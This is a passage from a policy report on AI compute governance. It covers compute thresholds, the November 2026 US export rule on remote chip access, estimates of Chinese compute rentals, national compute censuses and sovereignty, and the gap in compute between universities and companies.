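The provider's estimate can also be too low if the customer splits the work. Suppose the same customer rents 2,500 chips from each of four providers. Each provider calculates 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold, although the model receives four times as much. Training across distant data centres is difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data. It would be simpler for the customer to use the providers in turn, training for 25 days with one and then copying the weights to the next. Each provider would calculate 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the data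 centres would not need fast connections to each other.

A regulator could add up a customer's compute use across providers if every provider reported its large customers. The reporting threshold would have to be well below the legal threshold for a model, and the regulator would have to recognise the same customer under different company names.

### Why export controls missed rented chips

US export controls apply when someone ships or transmits goods, software or technology. A company in Beijing that rents a chip in Malaysia from a cloud provider never receives the chip. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that BIS had advised that its regulations didn't cover such services because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

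National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the headquarters rule of October 2023 didn't expressly cover chips rented to Chinese companies. These companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they apparently could rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). BIS could have attached conditions to chip export licences to limit whom foreign data centres served, but historically it had not. Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, though much less is known about how often they do. Carnegie suspects they prefer other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

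### The rule of November 2026

BIS restricted rentals abroad in an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule took effect on 19 November. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published that day. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* also gives 19 November, but ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) says the rule took effect when BIS issued it on 16 November.

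The main new control applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Exporters need a licence to supply one with advanced chips if they know that companies covered by the headquarters rule have, or will have, access to more than 12 million TPP of its computing power. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s would exceed the limit.

This threshold applies to computing capacity at any one time, whereas the European and Californian thresholds apply to the total computation used to train a model. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s could perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year, so a customer willing to wait that long could train a fairly large model without triggering the rule.

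BIS adds together chips in "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one cluster over several buildings. But the wording seems to let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, as long as it uses them separately or one after another.

An exporter counts as knowing about a prohibited use if it is aware that the use is highly probable. To show that it lacked this knowledge, BIS expects the exporter to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew. In practice, overseas data centres have to identify their customers if they want to keep buying chips.

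The rule also applies after a sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator needs authorisation if it later begins using its chips to provide the restricted access. Operators that were already providing it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments monthly. Separate licence requirements still apply to other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) mentions one for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception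 only for transactions between pre-approved companies.

The exemption for American companies covers only the five-country requirement, and WilmerHale notes that the data-centre control has no such exception. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it intends to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern. A lease of that size at a data centre abroad would now be more than 100 times the limit, even if the chips were only H100s.

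The data-centre control has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. It applies only if the data centre provides the compute exclusively for that purpose and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception could be large. ChinaTalk counted overseas data centres with probable Chinese tenants, and the company that runs the two biggest gets 69% of its revenue from a short-form video company, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance. The exception also depends on what the customer uses the compute for, which a provider can't normally observe. A customer could switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model without changing the bill.

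The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported. A Chinese company that loses access to a cluster in Malaysia could try to rent one in Virginia.

### Legal authority and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote access through cloud services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the bill as intended to clarify that export controls can apply to some foreign use of computers in the United States. The November rule doesn't cover such use. The bill has passed the House of Representatives but had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

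BIS's support for the bill suggested that it lacked the authority it now claims. The requirement is easiest to defend when it applies to new shipments of chips, since BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. It is harder to defend when an operator already has its chips and takes on a new customer. BIS treats that change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires authorisation under its regulations. WilmerHale also points out that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licences for current services would lift.

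BIS now also interprets the 2023 rule as having required a licence whenever a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. It asks companies that violated this requirement to report themselves. If BIS is right, rental businesses may have been breaking the law for three years while following what looked like its own advice. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

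Responsibility for the rule is also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it, but BIS will decide on licence applications. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred additional applications a year and has listed no factors for deciding them, so the rule's text gives little indication of how strictly BIS will apply it.

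### How much compute Chinese companies rent

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Singh, citing Nikkei Asia, writes that according to IFP's data, remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites the South China Morning Post for the quantities behind these shares. IFP estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which about 1 million are rented abroad. For 2027, it forecasts 8.8 million, with 2.8 million rented abroad. The rented share is therefore 22% in 2026, which "a quarter" rounds up, and 32% in 2027. IFP's totals include Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.

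The figures for smuggling and for Huawei's output are especially uncertain. An error in any input changes the estimated rented share, even if the estimate of rented chips is correct. Neither Singh nor ServerNews gives a range for the IFP figures.

ChinaTalk has published two estimates of its own. The table gives quantities in H100-equivalents, and an asterisk marks those calculated from the other figures in the row.

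| Estimate | Rented abroad | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | More than 0.9 million* | 2.8 million | More than a third |
| IFP, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22%* |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | About 6 million* | About a fifth |
| IFP, forecast for 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32%* |

For 2026, ChinaTalk and IFP give similar figures for the number of rented chips but differ more on the total. Dividing ChinaTalk's 1.2 million rented chips by IFP's total gives a share of 26%, while dividing IFP's 1 million by ChinaTalk's total gives 17%. A share of a quarter is plausible but towards the upper end of what these figures support.

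ChinaTalk's estimate of the share fell from over a third to a fifth in seven months because its estimate of the total roughly doubled. Some of that increase was probably real growth, but ChinaTalk had also adopted a new model. In its April article, ChinaTalk warned that the total was reliable only to within an order of magnitude and named remote access as one of the two main reasons.

The close agreement on rented chips is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have few sources for this number. ChinaTalk, which relies partly on Epoch AI's data on individual data centres, counts about 0.7 million H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are "likely Chinese". Three sites in Johor account for about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. If one of the three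 had other customers, the estimate could fall sharply. It would be too low if Chinese companies also rented large amounts through resellers or in data centres that nobody has connected to them.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses chip supply to estimate the most compute Chinese companies could have been renting. It starts with the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting the compute set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million. Chinese companies would reach this limit only by renting every available chip in the world.

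Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that recent models from four Chinese companies show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which the companies can't legally import. Even if he is right, his analysis can't show whether the companies rented the chips or smuggled them.

The share also depends on which compute is counted. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. This figure is probably more relevant to questions about frontier training, though ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

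According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress (IFP) used these findings to call for tighter limits on China's access to foreign clouds, on smuggling and on legal chip sales. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* describes selling H100s and H200s in meaningful volumes as a substantial departure from a strategy of denying powerful compute to rivals. A large estimate of remote access helps IFP's case for new restrictions, which is a reason to examine the estimate's assumptions, but ChinaTalk, which also favours the rule, arrived at a slightly lower share.

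### Privacy, customer flight and private clusters

Customer checks reveal information about many people who have done nothing wrong, because a data centre can't tell which customers have Chinese owners without checking all of them. Under the November rule, some of this information goes to the chip supplier. If the supplier runs its own cloud business, it would learn who rents from a rival. Usage records are also sensitive, since they can show when a start-up is training a new model and how large the model is. Heim, Fist and colleagues suggest relying on information that providers already hold and not inspecting the contents of customers' work. This protects code and data, but a government or competitor could still learn a company's plans from its bills.

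Customers who dislike the checks can also look for a provider with looser ones, which is a serious problem for a scheme that covers only one country's providers. The November rule is less vulnerable, because foreign providers also need chips made with American technology and BIS can block their next order. That threat has less influence over a provider that already has enough chips or can use Huawei's.

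ChinaTalk has estimated the effect of such leakage. In its model, the rule delays the growth of China's frontier compute by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028 for each additional ten percentage points of China's rented compute that it stops. If 30% of the rented compute moved out of the rule's reach, the delay would be more than three months shorter. About half the spread in the model's results comes from uncertainty about how much rented compute the rule would stop, which nobody can measure until BIS has begun deciding licences.

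A company with its own data centre has no cloud provider to check it. Google trains its models on its own chips, so a know-your-customer scheme would reveal more about Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly rent, than about Google. Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by requiring the owners of large clusters to report them, but that requirement ended with the order. Controls on China's use of rented compute abroad have the same gap. By IFP's figures for 2026, 3.6 million of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents are not rented abroad, so even a perfectly enforced rule would leave 78% of its compute unaffected.

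## Which countries host, own and operate AI compute

Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, from an operator headquartered in Singapore. The chips would appear under Malaysia in a dataset organised by location and under Singapore in one organised by operator. ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress would include them in China's total, because a Chinese company uses them.

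Governments' own records often don't show which countries host, own and operate AI compute. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) warns that few leaders know how much compute their countries already have. Researchers have built datasets from public sources instead, but these disagree even on whether the United States or China is ahead.

### The first census of cloud regions

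*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map where cloud customers can rent AI chips. Customers have to choose the region where a job will run, so providers list the chips available in each one. In October 2023 the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and recorded which regions offered any of five Nvidia GPUs. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong and Taiwan separately. Of these, 101 in 30 countries had at least one of the GPUs.

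The result depends heavily on the chip. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017 and the A100 in 2020, and the H100 was its best chip at the time of the census. No region offered the other two GPUs, the A800 and H800.

| Regions offering | World | United States | China | European Union | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five GPUs | 101 | 22 (22%) | 27 (27%) | 11 (11%) | 41 (41%) |
| V100 | 81 | 17 (21%) | 19 (23%) | 9 (11%) | 36 (44%) |
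| A100 | 48 | 18 (38%) | 9 (19%) | 8 (17%) | 13 (27%) |
| H100 | 9 | 8 (89%) | 0 | 1 (11%) | 0 |

China had the most GPU regions, but eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Someone could cite the first row to claim that the United States has about a fifth of the world's AI cloud regions, or the last row to claim that it has nearly all of them.

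Neither row reflects the number of chips, so a region with a few dozen H100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands. The researchers interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and none was willing or able to give quantities. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given GPU than regions elsewhere. If so, the census understates the American lead. The census also leaves out Google's TPUs and other custom chips, so a region that offered only TPUs would appear to have no AI compute.

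Lehdonvirta and colleagues group countries by the best chip on offer. The "Compute North" has A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training, and consists of 15 countries besides the United States and China. The 13 countries of the "Compute South" have only V100s, which are too slow for training large models but adequate for running them. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert", including nine that have cloud regions but none with these GPUs.

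Small changes could move a country from one group to another. Ten of the 15 countries in the Compute North had only one region with A100s. If a provider had withdrawn the A100 from that region, Germany or Canada would have moved to the Compute South. Italy, Sweden and Israel would have moved to the Compute Desert, because none of their regions offered V100s.

The groups describe what a customer of six companies could rent in a country, which may be very different from what the country has. Some placements are odd as a result. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is in the Compute South because its only GPU region offered V100s. Finland is in the Desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. LUMI doesn't count because it isn't a commercial cloud service.

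### Why the best chips were in the United States

US export controls explain why Chinese regions had no H100s, but not why Brazil or Switzerland had only V100s. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest two other reasons. New chips may reach American data centres first and spread later, because Nvidia's distribution network is strongest in the US. Or providers may prefer to put their best chips in a few large clusters, since few customers develop advanced models and those who do can send their training jobs abroad without losing much performance.

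If slow distribution is the cause, the gap for any given chip should close within a few years, but if economies of scale are the cause, the newest chips should remain concentrated in a few places even as older ones spread.

By the end of 2024, 24 countries had cloud compute suitable for training, compared with 17 in October 2023. This is consistent with both slow distribution and older chips spreading while the newest stay in large American clusters. A better test would compare how widely each generation of chip had spread at the same age.

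### The second census and the OECD's measure

The figure of 24 countries comes from *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a second census by the same researchers that added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions. AI chips were available in 132 of these regions, across 33 countries, with 26 of the regions in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union.

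Comparing the two censuses would suggest that the EU more than doubled its AI regions in about a year while China lost five. In South America, Argentina, Chile and Peru had GPU regions in the first census, but only Brazil had any in the second. Providers may have retired their V100s, or the researchers may have changed which chips qualify. European companies ran only six of the 132 regions, according to a 2025 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, so the new European providers can't account for much of the EU's increase of 16.

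The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, worked with the Oxford researchers to turn the census into a regular statistic. Its working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, describes the method. According to a summary, *The geography of AI compute*, the method covers nine providers that together account for more than 70% of world spending on public cloud services.

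The summary also reports that 101 of the 187 regions in the 2023 census were in OECD countries. By coincidence, 101 is also the number of regions worldwide that had GPUs. Adding up the rows for OECD members in the original census gives 101 regions of all kinds, only 52 of which had GPUs. Confusing the two figures would wrongly suggest that every GPU region was in an OECD country.

The OECD has since automated the count for its OECD.AI website, using software that queries the providers' systems directly. The software now counts "availability zones", the smaller units into which providers divide their regions. The new figures include TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, fixing one of the main faults of the first census. They cover seven providers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Huawei, which was in both Oxford censuses, is due to be added later, along with Oracle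 and CoreWeave, and its absence probably lowers China's count.

Each zone's tier depends on the best chip it offers. Tier 1 chips can train models, tier 2 chips can adapt or run existing models, tier 3 chips can only run them, and tier 4 chips are no use for AI. The A100 and B200 are both in tier 1, although the B200 has about seven times the total processing performance. Google's TPU v3 is listed in both tier 1 and tier 2.

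Changing the unit makes comparisons with the earlier censuses unreliable, because a region that a provider divides into three zones can now count three times without any added chips. The published shares can also mislead, because the OECD divides the number of zones in a tier by the country's total number of zones. A country whose only zone has a few A100s would score 100% for tier 1, while a country with 60 such zones out of 100 would score 60%.

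### Measuring performance

To measure how much computing power countries have, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* collects data on the size of individual clusters from company announcements, web searches and existing lists. It includes systems that use chips suitable for training AI models and that, when they began operating, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of these systems' total performance and China about 15%.

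That is a much larger American lead than the cloud censuses show. However, the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a single system can noticeably change a country's share. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had a capacity of about 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision, compared with 1.9 × 10²⁰ for all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined. Leaving out Colossus would reduce the American share from 75% to about 70%.

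Uneven coverage across countries would be a more serious problem. The dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers government systems better than company systems. If the dataset included 15% of capacity everywhere except China but only 7.5% in China, the true American share would be 65% and the Chinese share 26%. The researchers consider their country shares robust because they checked them against other data, but they could not tell whether an apparent rise in China's share to about 40% in early 2022 was real.

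The size of the American lead also depends on the numerical precision used to measure it. American systems had 4.8 times the performance of Chinese ones at 16-bit precision, but 7.7 times as much when counted in H100-equivalents (850,000 to 110,000). The paper calculates H100-equivalents from the lowest precision each chip supports, so chips without an 8-bit mode compare poorly with the H100's 8-bit speed. This probably explains the difference between the ratios, if more of the Chinese systems used such chips. The paper's text puts the American total at almost nine times China's, which matches neither ratio.

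The TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers published since 1993, gives nearly the opposite ranking. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a 2023 OECD report in which China had 32% of the listed systems, the United States 25% and the EU 21%. These shares count every machine equally, from the first to the 500th. The list also ranks systems by a 64-bit test designed for scientific computing, and owners choose whether to submit their machines. Companies have little reason to submit their AI clusters, and by 2025 they owned about 80% of the performance in the AI supercomputer dataset.

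| Source | What it counts | Date | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, using the TOP500 | Listed supercomputers | Published 2023 | 25% | 32% |
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues | Cloud regions with GPUs | October 2023 | 22% | 27% |
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues | Cloud regions with H100s | October 2023 | 89% | 0% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Cloud regions with AI chips | End of 2024 | 20% | 17% |
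| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 16-bit performance of known AI clusters | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |

Although its coverage is low, the last row is the best evidence of which country hosts the most AI computing power, because the other rows give a small site the same weight as an enormous one.

The Carnegie Endowment wrote in June 2026 that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil as of May 2025. That figure is so close to the US share in the supercomputer dataset that it probably comes from the same data, in which case it describes performance, not the number of clusters. Carnegie adds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It also names Australia, Italy and South Korea as allies without any major AI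 data centre known to be operating. All three are in the Compute North because the census counted any region with some A100s, while Carnegie was looking for the huge sites where companies train leading models.

Sales data cover far more of the world's chips than announcements do, because every chip has a buyer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about four-fifths of the AI compute sold from 2022 to 2025 went to cloud companies outside China, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. But a buyer's nationality doesn't show which country it installed the chips in.

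### Who operates the data centres

A data centre's operator may be subject to a foreign government's laws as well as those of the country where the data centre is located. For example, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law-enforcement agencies demand data that American companies hold abroad. Hawkins and colleagues therefore split "compute sovereignty", a term governments use for control over the compute they depend on, into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

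The United States looks much more powerful when regions with AI chips are counted by operator rather than by location. It hosts only 20% of the 132 regions, but according to the NZ Herald, American companies operate 87 of them, or 66%. Chinese companies operate 39 and European companies six. Of the 84 regions outside the United States and China, American and Chinese companies operate at least 78, or 93%, because European companies operate only six regions in total.

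This result partly reflects the choice of providers. All nine are American, Chinese or European, so the census could not have found a Japanese or Indian operator. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists two domestic companies, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, among the providers in South Korea. ITPro quotes the Oxford researchers as saying that if compute sovereignty means having data centres on home soil run by domestic operators, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. They add that local providers outside the census may make a meaningful contribution.

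At the third level, most countries depend on Nvidia. Chinese companies operated 19 AI regions outside China, and all but three used Nvidia's chips. At further levels covering chip factories and lithography machines, even the United States would depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands. Brookings (2026) concludes that sovereignty over the whole chain is infeasible for almost every country.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of operators in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries, starting with an AI search tool, and checked every entry by hand. By late 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects, worth $360 billion in total, in 123 countries outside the United States.

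| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies operated 27% of the projects reported to involve AI, but these projects made up 56% of the investment. In 26 countries, all the investment with a known operator was in projects run by American companies, and in eight it was all in projects run by Chinese companies.

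More than half the projects have no identified operator, so the American share of investment is very uncertain. It could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the unidentified operators are American, to 84%, if all of them are. Richardson and colleagues note that the share is about 75% among investments with a known operator, but this is a good estimate of the whole only if the other projects are similar. They may differ, because some planned projects had not yet chosen an operator and a local company may attract less press coverage than Microsoft.

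The search probably also favoured projects that governments had publicised, including those with famous foreign partners, because the first question put to the search tool was whether a country had any "sovereign compute projects", with partnerships with large companies as an example. Chinese projects are underrepresented because little information about them is public. The dataset also includes plans, so some of the $360 billion may never become a working data centre. About 12% of the projects had a serious reported setback, such as a delay or cancellation.

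Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute. They start from an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, that 54% of capacity is in the United States. They then assume that American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The title of Synergy's report indicates that the 54% refers to hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies. The 48% is a share of investment in a different sample, which includes government supercomputers and unbuilt projects. If all the unidentified operators were American, the same formula would give 93%. For AI alone, replacing the 54% with the 75% from the supercomputer dataset and using the 56% American share of AI investment gives 89%. Poor coverage of China could mean that the true figure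 is below 76%. The calculation supports the view that American jurisdiction extends well beyond American territory, but the 76% is only a rough guess.

A government can also have jurisdiction over a data centre without controlling it. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments can have claims over one data centre, and that the outcome depends on enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. A law that lets a government demand data doesn't necessarily let it order the operator to cut off a customer. If a government did give that order, the host country could forbid the operator to comply.

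### "More than 150 countries have nothing"

The New York Times article on AI computing hubs reported that 32 countries had a region with AI chips, which leaves roughly 160 of the world's 195 or so countries without one. The figure comes from the second Oxford census, which used the customer websites of nine cloud companies at the end of 2024.

"Nothing" is therefore too strong a word. Argentina counts as having "nothing" because none of the nine companies offered AI chips there, but the same article describes an AI computing hub at the National University of Córdoba, where a professor keeps ageing chips running in a converted room. Richardson and colleagues found data-centre projects in about 90 more countries than the census did, though many of those projects were only plans or were unrelated to AI.

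Others repeated the census's finding about where chips are located as a claim about who can use them. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* says that more than 150 nations have "virtually no access" to the compute needed for training, but the census had no data on who rented the chips. A developer in Nairobi who can afford it can open an account with Amazon and use a GPU in Ireland.

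Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* also broadens a figure about operators. According to the NZ Herald, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. *Tech sovereignty* says they manage 90% of "all AI compute" and predicts that the share of other countries' companies will probably double by 2030 from its current 10% "of global capacity". The census counted regions without measuring their capacity and excluded private clusters, so the forecast starts from a share that nobody had measured.

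The claim that Africa has under 1% of the world's compute is harder to trace. People repeat it about AI compute and about data centres in general, often without a date or a unit. In the 2023 census, Africa had three of the 187 cloud regions (1.6%), all in South Africa. It had one of the 101 regions with GPUs (0.99%) and none of the 48 with A100s. The 0.99% figure happens to fit the claim, but it is a share of regions, not of compute, and there is no evidence that the claim came from the census.

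The NZ Herald reports, based on a survey of the world's largest supercomputers, that one institute at Harvard University has more computing power than all African-owned facilities in Africa combined. Such a survey misses small systems, and "African-owned" excludes the data centres that foreign companies run there. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people, so a 1% or even 3% share of compute would be very low. But nobody can use the 1% figure to tell whether Africa is catching up until someone says what it refers to.

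### Does location matter if compute can be rented?

Distance causes few technical problems for training. The developer uploads the data, waits weeks for the training to finish and downloads the weights. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that developers outside the United States could usually send their training jobs there without much loss of performance.

Distance matters more when people use the model. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Nairobi is some 12,000 kilometres from the data centres of northern Virginia. A request and its answer therefore take at least 120 milliseconds to travel between them. That delay would be a nuisance in a voice conversation, but few people would notice it with a chatbot that takes several seconds to reply.

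A slow internet connection can be a bigger obstacle than distance. Uploading 10 terabytes of recordings takes about nine days at 100 megabits per second and a little over two hours at 10 gigabits per second. The NZ Herald describes Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages on computers outside Africa. Its employees do much of their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. Better connections might help Qhala as much as a local data centre would.

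By 2023, renting from American companies had not made up for the lack of local compute in poorer countries. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. High-income countries bought 84% of those American exports that year, and upper-middle-income countries bought 14%. Lower-middle-income countries bought only 2%, although they have around three billion people, and the share of low-income countries rounded to zero.

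These figures cover all cloud computing, most of which had nothing to do with AI in 2023. They also don't show why poor countries buy so little. Customers may lack money, fast connections or any need for the service, and a local data centre would at most improve the connections. Africa's demand for AI compute does seem to exceed its supply, according to Cassava, an African technology company that is spending $500 million on five data centres. It expects them to meet only 10–20% of the region's demand. Cassava benefits commercially from a high estimate of demand, but it is also risking its own money on that estimate.

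The location of compute also affects what governments can require of AI developers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that countries in the Compute North could require developers to have their algorithms and data audited before training on local chips. But developers who can easily send training jobs abroad can avoid countries with strict rules. A country with one suitable region out of dozens has little bargaining power. The United States has much more, because developers would struggle to find clusters of the same size elsewhere. Countries in the Compute South may have more influence over the use of models than over training, since companies have some reason to run models near their users. However, a company could often serve those users from a neighbouring country.

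The strongest reason for a country to have compute within its borders is the risk that a foreign government or company will cut off access. The US rules on remote access show that such decisions can come suddenly. Local data centres give some protection if the operator is also local, though the country will still need to import its next generation of chips.

Governments are spending heavily on this kind of protection. In CNAS's tracker of government-backed projects, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59% are for infrastructure, and governments announced more of these in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Many of the products on sale to them come from the companies they hope to depend on less. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that they can increase domestic control over computers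 and data, but often change the form of the customer's dependence without reducing it.

Australia had nine cloud regions in the 2023 census, as many as Japan, and American or Chinese providers owned all of Australia's. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia mistakes having data centres on its soil for sovereignty. It also argues that running all the AI models the country needs in Australian-owned data centres would be inefficient and probably infeasible.

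A cheaper option is to require local ownership only where a cutoff or a foreign demand for data would do the most harm. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act does this, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. Its four tiers set different requirements for European ownership and location depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. To apply such a rule, officials need to know who owns and operates each data centre, but this information is missing for more than half the projects that Richardson and colleagues found.

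## Access among universities, companies and individual researchers

The United States hosts more AI compute than any other country, but some American academics have hardly any. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) includes a report from a professor whose liberal arts college had no computing cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards that cost about $1,300 each. Researchers have tried to measure this inequality mainly by counting publications and asking people what compute they can use.

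### Publication records

In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs did unexpectedly well in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and AI researchers soon began using far more compute. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied who published more at AI conferences after that and who published less. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 prestigious computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019, ten of which were AI conferences.

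The study uses generalised synthetic control to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without the 2012 change. The method finds trends shared by the other 47 conferences, measures how closely each AI conference followed them before 2012, and projects the AI conferences' later figures from those trends. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and projected number of papers. A paper counts towards a group if at least one author belongs to it, so a paper by researchers at Google and Stanford counts for both companies and universities.

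| Group | Estimated effect, papers per AI conference per year | Average across all conferences and years |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 | 23 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | 67 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | 20 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 | 22 |

The losses are relative to the projection, so a group could have published more papers than before 2012 and still show a loss. Each university's loss was also small. About nine of the ten AI conferences meet in a typical year, so universities ranked 201–300 lost a little over one paper each per year, while those in the top 50 gained about seven.

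If the other conferences are a fair comparison, these figures measure the effect of the rise of deep learning, the use of large neural networks. They don't isolate the effect of compute, because companies also had more data and were hiring away professors. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 academics whom large firms recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. To connect the shift to compute, they compared the words used in papers and found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than universities did. But hiring deep-learning professors would produce the same pattern even if the companies' computers were no better than the universities'.

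The paper also reports that historically Black colleges in the United States had 260 papers at AI conferences in twenty years, while Microsoft had 3,302. South Carolina State University accounts for 157 of the 260. Ahmed and Wahed sorted affiliations with software that accepts approximate matches, and reviewed by hand those it could not classify, so South Carolina State's large share could include papers from a university with a similar name.

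*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring compute. It uses a dataset of about 650 notable AI models and counts a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs produced around 65% of large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers produced around 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters (weights) released that year, companies alone built 16 and academic institutions alone built one.

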